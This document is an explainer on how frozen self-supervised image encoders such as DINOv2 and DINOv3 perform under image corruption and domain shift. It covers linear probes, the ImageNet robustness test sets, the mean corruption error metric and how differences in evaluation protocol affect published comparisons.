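# Frozen self-supervised image features as a baseline for robustness to corruption and domain shift

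## Frozen features, linear probes and the tests of robustness

An image classifier has an encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, and a head, which uses those features to choose a class. Engineers long trained the two together on labelled photographs of whatever the classifier had to recognise. Self-supervised learning trains the encoder separately, without human labels or captions, using targets that the training program computes from the images themselves. Weakly supervised learning uses noisy labels that come with the images, such as captions or hashtags. The best-known example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text.

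A user can freeze the weights of a self-supervised encoder and train only a small head for each new task. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet et al., 2023) introduced an encoder built for this use at Meta AI, and *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo et al., 2025) introduced a larger one. Researchers now often use such an encoder as a baseline for robustness, which is how well a classifier maintains its accuracy under distribution shift, when test images differ from the training images. They compare accuracy on test images that resemble the training images (in-distribution) with accuracy on images that differ from them (out-of-distribution).

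Comparing the robustness of frozen features with that of a network trained for the task is harder than the published tables make it look, because the two models usually differ in pretraining images, size and training objective, and often in test protocol too.

### From features to a classifier

Most of the comparisons start from ImageNet-1k, which holds 1,281,167 labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes and another 50,000 for validation. The simplest head is a linear probe, a single linear classifier on top of the frozen encoder. The procedure goes like this:

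1. Pass the labelled training photographs through the encoder and keep what comes out. DINOv2 is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches and processes them together with one extra slot, the class token, whose final value summarises the whole image. In the largest DINOv2 model that summary is a vector $z$ of 1,536 numbers.
2. Fit a linear layer to the labels. It computes $Wz + b$, one score per class, and the highest score wins. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$.
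3. Choose the training settings, such as the learning rate, by accuracy on the validation photographs.
4. Run the encoder and the chosen layer, both unchanged, on the shifted test images.

With the class token alone as input, the layer has about 1.5 million adjustable numbers, beside 1.1 billion frozen ones in the encoder.

Training details vary between papers. In the DINOv2 paper, Oquab and colleagues train each probe for 12,500 steps and try 13 learning rates, features from the last layer or the last four, and the class token with or without an average of the patch features. They report the best validation accuracy among the resulting 52 probes. The search takes little extra compute because the encoder runs once per batch and feeds every probe. Siméoni and colleagues use only the class token, train for ten passes over the data and search 30 combinations of learning rate and weight decay.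 They also enlarge the images so that each yields 1,024 patches, whereas the robustness tests in the DINOv2 paper use images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 256 patches. The same encoder can therefore have different scores in the two papers.

Picking the best of 52 probes on the validation set slightly inflates the validation score. The shifted sets play no part in the choice, with the small exception of ImageNet-C, which consists of distorted copies of the same validation photographs.

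In a network trained end to end, the error on each labelled image changes every layer, so the labels shape the features themselves. Fine-tuning does the same from a better starting point, the weights of a pretrained encoder. Both produce a task-trained classifier. If cows in the training set mostly stand on grass, such a classifier can learn features for grass and use them to predict "cow". A linear probe can't learn new features, but it can still put a large weight on a grass feature that the encoder already has, so freezing limits this kind of shortcut without ruling it out. Oquab and colleagues point out that most published results on the shifted sets come from networks fine-tuned end to end on ImageNet, so a table that lists these alongside linear probes compares training procedures as well as encoders.

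### How DINOv2 learns

DINOv2 trains two networks of the same design, a student and a teacher, and gives them different crops of the same photograph, some large and some small. DINOv3 keeps this scheme. It cuts two large crops and eight small ones from each photograph and gives the teacher only the large ones.

Each network passes its class token through a small extra module that outputs scores for a long list of "prototypes", about 128,000 of them in DINOv2. These work like categories without names. A softmax turns the student's scores into a probability distribution $p_s$, and a similar step gives $p_t$ for the teacher. The image-level loss is the cross-entropy between them:

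$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO}} = -\sum p_t \log p_s$$

Suppose there were only three prototypes, and the teacher's output was (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the student's was (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The loss would be 0.89. If the student matched the teacher exactly, the loss would fall to 0.80, its minimum for that teacher output. To reach the minimum across millions of photographs, the student must assign a crop of a dog's ear and a crop of the whole dog to the same prototypes, so its features must encode what the crops have in common.

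Only the student learns from this loss. The teacher's weights $\theta_t$ are a running average of the student's weights $\theta_s$:

$$\theta_t \leftarrow m\,\theta_t + (1-m)\,\theta_s$$

The factor $m$ rises from 0.994 to 1 during training, so each step moves the teacher at most 0.6% of the way towards the student, and the target changes slowly enough for the student to follow.

Two networks could agree perfectly by giving the same output for every image, but that output would carry no information about the images. DINOv2 discourages this in two ways. It normalises the teacher's outputs with the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm to spread each batch of images over the prototypes, and it adds a penalty, called KoLeo, that grows when an image's feature vector lies very close to its nearest neighbour in the batch.

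For the patch-level loss, the program hides some of the student's patches but leaves the teacher's visible, and the student must match the teacher's output at the hidden positions. This pushes each patch's features to describe what is at that spot, based on its surroundings. When Oquab and colleagues removed this loss, the score for labelling every pixel of a scene dropped from 47.1 to 44.2, while accuracy fell only from 85.8% to 85.3% on ImageNet and from 72.8% to 72.0% on ImageNet-A. Most of the performance on whole-image tests of robustness therefore seems to come from the image-level loss.

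The largest DINOv2 model learned in this way from 142 million web images. The small, base and large versions were distilled from it, which means they were trained to reproduce its outputs. Because these smaller models benefit from a billion-parameter teacher, comparing them with supervised networks trained without one is not a like-for-like comparison, even when the parameter counts match. DINOv3 scales the scheme to 6.7 billion parameters and adds a late training phase that keeps the similarities between patches from degrading.

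### The test sets

The usual robustness tests all reuse ImageNet's classes, so a classifier trained on ImageNet can be tested on them without retraining. The tests change quite different things about the images.

**Synthetic corruption.** Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of distortion to the ImageNet validation photographs. Three are kinds of noise, four are kinds of blur, four are weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four are digital (contrast, elastic warping, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each is applied at five severities, giving 75 versions of every photograph. The object and its label stay the same. The benchmark's rules allow training with other distortions but discourage training on these.

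Hendrycks and Dietterich also supplied four extra corruptions for tuning, and some later work includes them in its tests. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), for instance, tests on 19 types and samples 100,000 images at each severity. "ImageNet-C" averages from different papers may therefore not cover the same images. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) lists newer sets with different distortions, including one that uses the 3D geometry of the scene to make effects such as fog more realistic.

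**Changes of style.** ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, origami figures, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, gathered them mainly from Flickr. Paid annotators checked the labels, and then graduate students did. ImageNet had left such images out because its annotators were told to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings".

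ImageNet-R has only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so researchers usually limit the classifier's answers to those 200 and compare its error on ImageNet-R with its error on ImageNet images of the same classes. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, gets 7.9% of those ImageNet images wrong and 63.9% of the ImageNet-R renditions, a gap of 56 points. Using its 23.9% error over all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the baseline would wrongly reduce the gap to 40 points.

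ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, collected them with Google Image searches for "sketch of" each class name, cleaned the results by hand, and added flipped and rotated copies to classes with too few images. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) treats ImageNet-Sketch as a semantic subset of ImageNet-R. A gain on both is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a gain on two unrelated shifts.

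**Selected hard examples.** ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 unmodified photographs in 200 classes, all of which ResNet-50 misclassified. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded large numbers of labelled images and removed every one that their ResNet-50 classifiers recognised. This filter reduced 81,413 dragonfly pictures to 8,925. A limit on repeats of the same mistake cut them to 1,452, and the final selection by hand kept 80. The researchers estimate human accuracy on the finished set at roughly 90%. DenseNet-121, a convolutional network not used in the filtering, reaches about 2%.

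ImageNet-A consists of images that a supervised ResNet-50 misclassified, so outperforming ResNet-50 on it is little evidence that frozen features are robust. Other convolutional networks also do badly on these images, but a network that tends to make different errors from ResNet-50 may score higher for that reason alone.

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) exerts more control over what makes its images hard. Crowd workers photographed household objects in their own homes, with randomly assigned backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. The dataset has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet. On the shared classes, the performance of ImageNet-trained networks fell by 40 to 45%. ObjectNet has no training set, and its terms of use forbid updating any model on the images.

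**A fresh sample.** ImageNet-V2 tries to change nothing. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated ImageNet's own collection process and drew 10,000 new photographs. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points, far more than the sampling error of about one point. The ranking of the models barely moved, and a straight line fits the results well:

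$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

A network that scores 80% on the old set should score about 68.6% on the new one. Effective robustness, a later measure that corrects for clean accuracy, is how far a model's accuracy lies above a trend like this one. The size of the drop is disputed. Engstrom and colleagues later estimated that correcting for a bias in how the new images were selected leaves a drop of less than 3.6 points. The DINOv3 paper uses ImageNet-V2 mainly to check for overfitting to the validation photographs, a purpose it suits better than testing robustness.

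### Mean corruption error

For most of these sets the score is plain accuracy. ImageNet-C has its own measure, and it is easy to misread. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's error under each corruption by the error of a fixed reference, AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Write $E^f_{s,c}$ for the error rate of classifier $f$ under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

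$$\text{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions, multiplied by 100. Lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and a worse network can score above 100.

A classifier can have a low mCE simply because it makes few errors on any image, clean or corrupted. The relative version subtracts the clean error first, so that only the damage done by the corruption counts:

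$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

Averaging over the corruptions gives relative mCE.

The example below uses a benchmark with only two corruptions, Gaussian noise and brightness. The AlexNet errors are real and are averaged over the five severities. Classifiers P and Q are invented.

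| | Clean error | Error, noise | Error, brightness | Average corrupted error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 88.6% | 56.5% | 72.6% | 100 | 100 |
| P | 10.0% | 31.0% | 11.9% | 21.5% | 28.0 | 30.6 |
| Q | 10.0% | 19.5% | 19.2% | 19.4% | 28.0 | 45.9 |

For P, the noise ratio is 31.0 / 88.6 = 0.35 and the brightness ratio is 11.9 / 56.5 = 0.21. Their average is 0.28, which gives an mCE of 28, while P misclassifies 21.5% of the corrupted images. Q has the same mCE but makes fewer mistakes. The error rate for a given mCE depends on which corruptions the errors fall under, because a mistake under brightness, where AlexNet makes fewer errors, raises the mCE more than a mistake under noise. On the real benchmark, AlexNet's error rate averages 78.9% over the 15 corruptions, so a classifier with an mCE of 28 and the same ratio for every corruption would misclassify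 about 22% of the images.

Relative mCE exaggerates this effect. Brightness adds only 13 points to AlexNet's clean error, so the 9.2 points it adds to Q's become a ratio of 0.71, which dominates Q's score. In the real results, SqueezeNet, a very small network, has a relative error of 229 for JPEG compression.

Even so, relative mCE shows how much corruption raises a model's error, which mCE alone does not. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, mCE improved from 100 to 76.7, while relative mCE worsened slightly from 100 to 105.0. ResNet-50 made fewer mistakes on corrupted images because it made fewer mistakes on all images, but corruption raised its error slightly more than AlexNet's. Any encoder with high clean accuracy could likewise have a good mCE without being less affected by corruption. The main robustness tables for DINOv2 and DINOv3 give only one ImageNet-C figure per model, which isn't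 enough to calculate relative mCE because that requires the error for each corruption.

### Two meanings of domain generalisation

In the strict sense, domain generalisation means training on labelled images from several domains and testing on a domain not used in training. PACS, a standard dataset for this, has 9,991 images of seven classes in four domains: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch (*Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, 2025). Researchers train on three domains, test on the fourth, and repeat until they have tested on each one. Because the training data cover several domains, they reveal that a cue is unreliable if it predicts "horse" in photographs but fails in cartoons.

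The DINO papers use "domain generalization" differently. Oquab and colleagues head their table of results on ImageNet-A, -R, -C and -Sketch "Domain Generalization with a linear probe", and Siméoni and colleagues write of "Domain Generalization from ImageNet". Both train the probe on ImageNet photographs alone, with no second labelled domain for comparison, so whatever carries over to sketches or fog must already be in the frozen features. A good score is therefore evidence about the encoder, but it doesn't show that the probe would beat the specialised methods developed for PACS, which solve a different problem with different information.

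Both senses share a weakness in that they define "unseen" by the labelled images only. When Wang and colleagues ran their method on PACS, they started from an AlexNet already trained on ImageNet, and got 88.6% accuracy with photographs as the held-out domain against 62.6% with sketches. Photographs were hardly new to that network. Web-scale pretraining can also include drawings. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining on about a billion Instagram images helped on ImageNet-R, but they declined to count the gain as robustness because Instagram, unlike ImageNet, contains many renditions.

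## What the DINOv2 and DINOv3 papers measured

Each paper's main evidence of robustness is a single table of linear-probe scores. The two tables use different image sizes, comparison models and searches over probe settings, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

### DINOv2 at 224 pixels

In 2023, Oquab and colleagues compared their four DINOv2 models with four other frozen encoders. One was OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP whose large ViT-G version learned from two billion captioned web images. The other three were self-supervised. They were MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, iBOT, the method that DINOv2 extends, and the original DINO. The table below leaves out the original DINO, which had an mCE of 56.6. Every score except mCE is an accuracy in per cent.

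| Frozen encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | mCE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-G | 86.2 | 63.8 | 87.8 | 66.4 | 45.3 |
| MAE ViT-H | 76.6 | 10.2 | 34.4 | 21.9 | 61.4 |
| iBOT ViT-L | 82.3 | 41.5 | 51.0 | 38.5 | 43.9 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S (21M parameters) | 81.1 | 33.5 | 53.7 | 41.2 | 54.4 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B (86M) | 84.5 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 50.6 | 42.7 |
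| DINOv2 ViT-L (300M) | 86.3 | 71.3 | 74.4 | 59.3 | 31.5 |
| DINOv2 ViT-g (1.1B) | 86.5 | 75.9 | 78.8 | 62.5 | 28.2 |

The largest DINOv2 model is far ahead of the older self-supervised encoders. It beats iBOT by 34.4 points on ImageNet-A, 27.8 on ImageNet-R and 24.0 on ImageNet-Sketch. (The paper's running text gives these gains as 29.6, 22.1 and 23.0, which don't match its own table.)

DINOv2 is 12 points more accurate than OpenCLIP on the hard photographs of ImageNet-A and has a much lower mCE, but it is 9 points less accurate on ImageNet-R and 4 points less accurate on sketches. The mCE gap is the most informative of these differences because the two encoders are almost equally accurate on clean photographs, with error rates of 13.8% for OpenCLIP and 13.5% for DINOv2. If the ratio of each encoder's error to AlexNet's were the same for every corruption, OpenCLIP would misclassify about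 36% of the corrupted images and DINOv2 about 22%. Corruption would then add roughly 22 points to OpenCLIP's error and 9 to DINOv2's. These are only estimates, but the difference in clean accuracy is too small to explain the gap.

mCE falls as model size increases, from 54.4 for ViT-S to 42.7 for ViT-B, 31.5 for ViT-L and 28.2 for ViT-g. Some of that drop reflects better recognition of any image, but by the same arithmetic, the estimated damage from corruption also shrinks, from about 24 points to 18, 11 and 9. Between ViT-L and ViT-g, clean accuracy rises by only 0.2 points while mCE drops by 3.3. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of size, because the three smaller models were distilled from the largest.

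Size also seems to matter more for some shifts than for others. DINOv2's small ViT-S beats iBOT's much larger ViT-L on renditions and sketches, but does worse on ImageNet-A and has a much higher mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C. For choosing a small frozen encoder for noisy or blurred images, the ImageNet-C result for that size is a better guide than the largest model's result.

### DINOv3 at 1,024 patches

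DINOv3 (Siméoni et al., 2025) compared its 6.7-billion-parameter model with stronger competitors than DINOv2 had. Two were CLIP-style encoders, Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2, each trained on more than 40 billion image-text pairs. The comparison also included EVA-CLIP, a CLIP-style model with 18 billion parameters; AIMv2, which is trained to predict both pixels and text; and AM-RADIO, which is trained to imitate several other encoders.

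*DINOv3* also compared two self-supervised encoders that follow the DINOv2 method. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced Web-DINO, which has up to 7 billion parameters and was trained on two billion web images. *Franca* (Venkataramanan, Pariza and colleagues, 2025) modified the method and used only public training data.

| Frozen encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | mCE |
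|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Self-supervised* | | | | | | |
| DINOv3 7B | 88.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 86.9 | 79.0 | 19.6 |
| DINOv2 ViT-g | 87.3 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 81.7 | 66.4 | 24.1 |
| Web-DINO 7B | 85.9 | 75.6 | 64.0 | 71.6 | 69.7 | 31.2 |
| Franca ViT-g | 84.8 | 67.6 | 49.5 | 56.5 | 54.5 | 40.0 |
| *Weakly supervised* | | | | | | |
| Perception Encoder ViT-G | 89.3 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 89.0 | 80.2 | 22.7 |
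| SigLIP 2 ViT-g | 89.1 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 84.6 | 78.6 | 30.0 |
| AIMv2 3B | 87.9 | 82.3 | 67.1 | 74.5 | 69.0 | 29.5 |
| EVA-CLIP 18B | 87.9 | 85.2 | 64.0 | 81.6 | 71.9 | 33.0 |
| *Imitates several encoders* | | | | | | |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 ViT-g | 88.0 | 83.8 | 67.1 | 81.3 | 68.4 | 27.1 |

DINOv3 has the lowest mCE. Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 are both slightly more accurate on clean photographs, so clean accuracy again can't be the reason. By the same rough conversion as before, corruption adds about 4 points to DINOv3's error, 7 to Perception Encoder's and 13 to SigLIP 2's.

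On the other shifts, DINOv3 has caught up with the weakly supervised encoders but does not beat the best of them. Perception Encoder leads it by 1.1 points on ImageNet-R, 0.6 on sketches, 2.1 on ImageNet-A and 1.2 on ObjectNet. Sampling error is small. For a score near 87% on the 7,500 images of ImageNet-A, the standard error is about 0.4 points. But Siméoni and colleagues report one score per encoder and don't give the spread over repeated runs, so the smallest gaps may not mean much.

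The larger change is from DINOv2 to DINOv3, which scores 10.0 points higher on ImageNet-R, 5.9 on sketches, 5.2 on ImageNet-A and 12.6 on ObjectNet under the same protocol. DINOv3 mostly removes the weakness on changes of style that DINOv2 showed against OpenCLIP. The two models differ in size, data and length of training, so the table doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the gain.

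DINOv3 also has more than three times as many parameters as Perception Encoder's ViT-G, which has about 1.9 billion. A second table in the DINOv3 paper compares encoders of similar size, with these results on two of the shifted sets:

| Size and encoder | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B: DINOv3 | 76.7 | 64.1 |
| ViT-B: SigLIP 2 | 80.6 | 66.9 |
| ViT-B: Perception Encoder | 68.4 | 57.9 |
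| ViT-L: DINOv3 | 88.1 | 74.8 |
| ViT-L: SigLIP 2 | 89.2 | 75.0 |
| ViT-L: Perception Encoder | 87.7 | 74.9 |

The three score nearly the same at ViT-L, and SigLIP 2 is clearly ahead at ViT-B. This table has no ImageNet-C column, so the paper shows DINOv3's lead on corruption only for the 7B model. It gives no mCE for ViT-B or ViT-L, which are much more practical to use.

The following results from 2026 papers can't be ranked against DINOv3's 19.6, because none of them is an mCE. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) gives 89.3% for a linear probe on ordinary ImageNet, the same as Perception Encoder in the table above. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) uses DINOv3's training data and tests whole-image features by zero-shot and nearest-neighbour classification on ImageNet. (A zero-shot classifier compares the image with the class names as text, and needs no labelled photographs.) *Clipstral*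 (Csákány, 2026) compares 14 encoders by zero-shot tests on 37 image and video benchmarks. Meta had released a ready-made ImageNet probe only for DINOv3's 7B model, and *CanViT* (2026) adds probes for the five smaller vision transformers. These match or exceed the official scores on ImageNet-ReaL, a relabelled version of the validation set, and so replicate DINOv3's results on clean images.

### Why DINOv2 moved from 28.2 to 24.1

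DINOv2 ViT-g has an mCE of 28.2 in its own paper and 24.1 in the DINOv3 paper. DINOv3's mCE is 19.6, an improvement of 4.5 under the DINOv3 paper's protocol. Comparing 19.6 with the original 28.2 would give an improvement of 8.6, almost half of which would come from the change in protocol.

The most obvious change is the larger input, which has 1,024 patches instead of 256, so each patch covers a quarter as much of the scene. Siméoni and colleagues used 1,024 patches for every encoder, so images were 448 pixels wide for encoders with 14-pixel patches, such as DINOv2, and 512 pixels wide for those with 16-pixel patches, such as DINOv3. DINOv3's input therefore has about 31% more pixels than DINOv2's.

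The DINOv3 paper also uses a later DINOv2 checkpoint with registers, which are extra input slots meant to clean up the patch features. Its probe search covers fewer kinds of feature but includes learning rates up to 5, compared with a maximum of 0.5 in the DINOv2 paper. Training length is probably not a factor, because ten passes over ImageNet in batches of 1,024 come to about 12,500 steps, the same number as in the DINOv2 paper.

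On clean photographs, the DINOv2 paper reports a probe accuracy of 86.5% at 224 pixels and 86.7% at 448. The DINOv3 paper gives 87.3% for DINOv2. The larger input therefore accounts for about 0.2 of the 0.8 points between 86.5% and 87.3%, and the rest presumably comes from the changes in checkpoint and probe.

That split may not hold for corrupted images. According to the appendix to the DINOv3 paper, Siméoni and colleagues scaled the shorter side of images in all the ImageNet test sets to the chosen length, then cropped out the central square. The appendix doesn't give the original size of the ImageNet-C images, but the usual download contains images already cropped to 224 by 224 pixels. If they used those, scaling would have doubled the width without adding detail. Enlarging also smooths the image between neighbouring pixels and spreads each speck of noise over a larger area, which could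 make some corruptions easier to tolerate. Running one checkpoint and one probe recipe at both sizes would settle the question, but neither paper does this for ImageNet-C.

Adding or subtracting a fixed amount also doesn't convert scores from one paper to the other. On ImageNet-R, the change of protocol raises DINOv2's score by 0.3 points for ViT-S, 5.1 for ViT-B, 4.7 for ViT-L and 2.3 for ViT-g.

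A larger input lowers the accuracy of some networks. Siméoni and colleagues tested ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, at 256 and 512 pixels. At the larger size, the large version trained on ImageNet-22k labels fell from 58.4% to 46.6% on ImageNet-R, but only from 89.6% to 88.1% on ImageNet-ReaL. The version distilled from DINOv3 improved slightly on ImageNet-R, from 81.3% to 82.4%, and gained 5.9 points on ObjectNet. Sensitivity to input size depends partly on design and training. Csákány built Clipstral to process images at their native size, and its zero-shot accuracy holds steady from 224 to 1,036 pixels.

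A test at one large image size favours encoders trained on large images. DINOv2 had a short final training phase at 518 pixels, and DINOv3 had one with crops of 512 and 768 pixels, but some of the models they were compared with had no such phase.

### Web-DINO, Franca and the limits of scale

Larger networks were not always more robust in the DINOv3 paper's comparison. Fan and colleagues trained Web-DINO with the published DINOv2 code and recipe, but scaled the network to about six times the size of DINOv2's ViT-g. Its mCE is worse than DINOv2's, at 31.2 against 24.1, and it scores 10 points lower on ImageNet-A. It does better only on ObjectNet, by 3.3 points. EVA-CLIP, the largest network in the table at 18 billion parameters, has the worst mCE of the weakly supervised encoders.

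Web-DINO's training data is one likely reason for its weaker robustness. Oquab and colleagues trained DINOv2 on images selected for their similarity to ImageNet and other standard datasets, and their comparison of training sets suggests that this selection helps on ImageNet-A. Fan and colleagues trained Web-DINO on two billion web images collected for CLIP-style training. They acknowledge that DINOv2's data is closer to the classic benchmarks, and warn that the two models' training also differed in resolution, because they trained at 224 pixels without a high-resolution phase to match CLIP's input. Web-DINO is therefore good evidence that size alone doesn't ensure robustness, but weaker evidence about how robust a 7B model of this kind could be.

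Franca has the worst mCE in the table, 40.0, although it is self-supervised and about the same size as DINOv2 ViT-g. That number may be less reliable than the others, because Venkataramanan and colleagues report much higher scores for the same model on three of the other datasets than the table does.

| Encoder and source of the scores | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
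| DINOv2 ViT-g, DINOv2 paper | 86.5 | 75.9 | 78.8 | 62.5 |
| DINOv2 ViT-g, DINOv3 paper | 87.3 | 81.7 | 81.1 | 65.4 |
| Franca ViT-g, Franca paper | 86.0 | 75.6 | 75.8 | 60.6 |
| Franca ViT-g, DINOv3 paper | 84.8 | 56.5 | 67.6 | 49.5 |

Franca nearly matches DINOv2 in the Franca paper but trails it by 25 points on ImageNet-A in the DINOv3 paper. The DINOv3 paper's protocol raised DINOv2's scores and lowered Franca's.

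Input size could explain much of this. Venkataramanan and colleagues trained their smaller ViT-L at up to 518 pixels in a late phase, but lacked the computing power to do the same for their largest model. Siméoni and colleagues then tested that largest model at 448 pixels. The supervised ConvNeXt also shows a similar pattern, with a small loss on clean photographs and a large one on renditions. This explanation is an inference, and differences in the probes may have contributed. Still, Franca's 40.0 probably overstates how fragile the encoder is at the input size it was trained for, and the Franca paper has no ImageNet-C score to check against.

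MAE is a safer example of a self-supervised encoder with weak robustness. In the DINOv2 paper's test at 224 pixels, MAE's ViT-H has an mCE of 61.4, worse than the 54.4 of DINOv2's much smaller ViT-S. Oquab and colleagues note that MAE's features need supervised fine-tuning to work well, so a frozen test doesn't show how well MAE performs after fine-tuning. But the choice of self-supervised method clearly matters for anyone who plans to keep the encoder frozen.

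In the Franca paper, Venkataramanan and colleagues retrained DINOv2's ViT-L on ImageNet-21k, a public set of about 13 million images, without distilling from a larger teacher. The retrained model scored 61.5% on ImageNet-A, 61.0% on ImageNet-R and 45.4% on sketches, compared with 71.3%, 74.4% and 59.3% for the official ViT-L. Both the data and the distillation changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the gap of 10 to 14 points.

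The Franca paper's table caption describes all the scores as linear probing, but the ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R figures for two weakly supervised models, the ViT-L versions of SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, are identical to the zero-shot scores in the DINOv3 paper. On ImageNet-R, the DINOv3 paper reports 95.7% zero-shot and 89.2% with a linear probe for SigLIP 2 ViT-L, and 95.2% and 87.7% for Perception Encoder. Comparing one encoder's zero-shot score with another's score from a probe trained on photographs can therefore overstate the difference between their features by several points.

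### The missing task-trained classifiers

DINOv2's robustness table supports the claim that DINOv2's features are more robust than those of earlier self-supervised encoders, and more robust to corruption than OpenCLIP's. The table includes no task-trained classifier, so it can't show that a frozen encoder generalises better than a network trained for the task. A reader can't simply add a score from another paper to make that comparison, because most published results, as Oquab and colleagues warn, come from fine-tuned models.

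The DINOv2 paper also tests whether the model can be fine-tuned. Training the whole ViT-g on ImageNet labels raised clean accuracy from 86.5% to 88.5% at 224 pixels and from 86.7% to 88.9% at 448. The paper does not report how the fine-tuned models performed on the shifted sets. Those scores would have shown whether the gain of about two points came with a loss of robustness, with the architecture and pretraining held constant.

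The DINOv3 table lists three supervised networks for reference, but under a different protocol and without ImageNet-C scores. The paper's most direct test of a frozen encoder against task-trained ones is in object detection, which requires drawing a box around each object and naming it. Siméoni and colleagues trained a detector with 100 million parameters on top of the frozen 7B encoder and compared it with systems whose encoders had been fine-tuned for detection. They used COCO, a standard set of photographs, and COCO-O, which has the same object categories under six kinds of distribution shift. They scored each system by mean average precision, where higher is better.

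| Detection system | Encoder | COCO | COCO-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 with Plain-DETR | 7B, frozen | 65.6 | 66.4 |
| Perception Encoder (spatial version) with DETA | 1.9B, fine-tuned | 65.3 | 64.0 |
| EVA-02 with Co-DETR | 300M, fine-tuned | 65.4 | 63.7 |

The three systems score within 0.3 points of each other on COCO, but the one with the frozen encoder leads by at least 2.4 points on COCO-O. Better detection in general can't explain that lead, because the COCO scores are so close. However, the frozen encoder is 3.5 to more than 20 times as large as the others, and the detectors also differ. The result shows that a system with a frozen encoder can do better under shift than strong fine-tuned systems, but not whether freezing contributed to the lead.

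## Comparisons with supervised networks of similar size

The DINOv2 paper compares its frozen encoders only with other frozen encoders, but other papers report ImageNet-C scores for supervised classifiers of similar size. At about 90 million parameters, frozen DINOv2 scores about the same as good networks trained on ImageNet-1k alone, and worse than most of those also trained on a larger labelled dataset. At about 300 million parameters, it is well ahead. Matching by parameter count favours DINOv2, because its smaller models were distilled from one with 1.1 billion parameters.

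### ImageNet-C scores by parameter count

Among the supervised networks in the table below, ConvNeXt (*A ConvNet for the 2020s*, 2022) is purely convolutional. *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* (Yu, Si and colleagues, 2022) presents CAFormer, which uses convolutions in its first two stages and transformer attention layers in its last two. FAN is a transformer designed for robustness. Other rows show existing networks trained on altered images. Adversarial training alters the images to mislead the network, while PRIME and DeepAugment distort them in varied ways.

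In the table, "ImageNet-1k" marks networks trained only on that set. "ImageNet-21k" marks networks trained first on about 14 million labelled images in 21,841 classes, a set that some papers call ImageNet-22k, and then on ImageNet-1k. The DINOv2 encoders were trained on 142 million unlabelled images, and only their probes used ImageNet-1k labels.

| Network | Parameters | Training images | mCE (lower is better) | Source of score |
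|---|---|---|---|---|
| *20 to 30 million* | | | | |
| DINOv2 ViT-S, frozen | 21M | 142M unlabelled | 54.4 | original paper |
| ConvNeXt-T | 29M | ImageNet-1k | 53.2 | original paper |
| ResNet-50 | 26M | ImageNet-1k | 76.7 | original paper |
| ResNet-50, PRIME and DeepAugment | 26M | ImageNet-1k | 51.3 | leaderboard |
| *75 to 100 million* | | | | |
| DINOv2 ViT-B, frozen | 86M | 142M unlabelled | 42.7 | original paper |
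| ConvNeXt-B | 89M | ImageNet-1k | 46.8 | original paper |
| ConvNeXt-B, 384 pixels | 89M | ImageNet-21k | 43.1 | original paper |
| DiscreteViT | 87M | ImageNet-1k | 46.2 | leaderboard |
| DiscreteViT | 87M | ImageNet-21k | 38.7 | leaderboard |
| FAN-L-Hybrid | 77M | ImageNet-1k | 43.0 | leaderboard |
| FAN-L-Hybrid | 77M | ImageNet-21k | 35.8 | leaderboard |
| ViT-B, adversarial training | 87M | ImageNet-1k | 41.4 | leaderboard |
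| ViT-B, adversarial training | 87M | ImageNet-21k | 36.8 | leaderboard |
| CAFormer-B36 | 99M | ImageNet-1k | 42.6 | leaderboard |
| CAFormer-B36 | 99M | ImageNet-21k | 31.8 | leaderboard |
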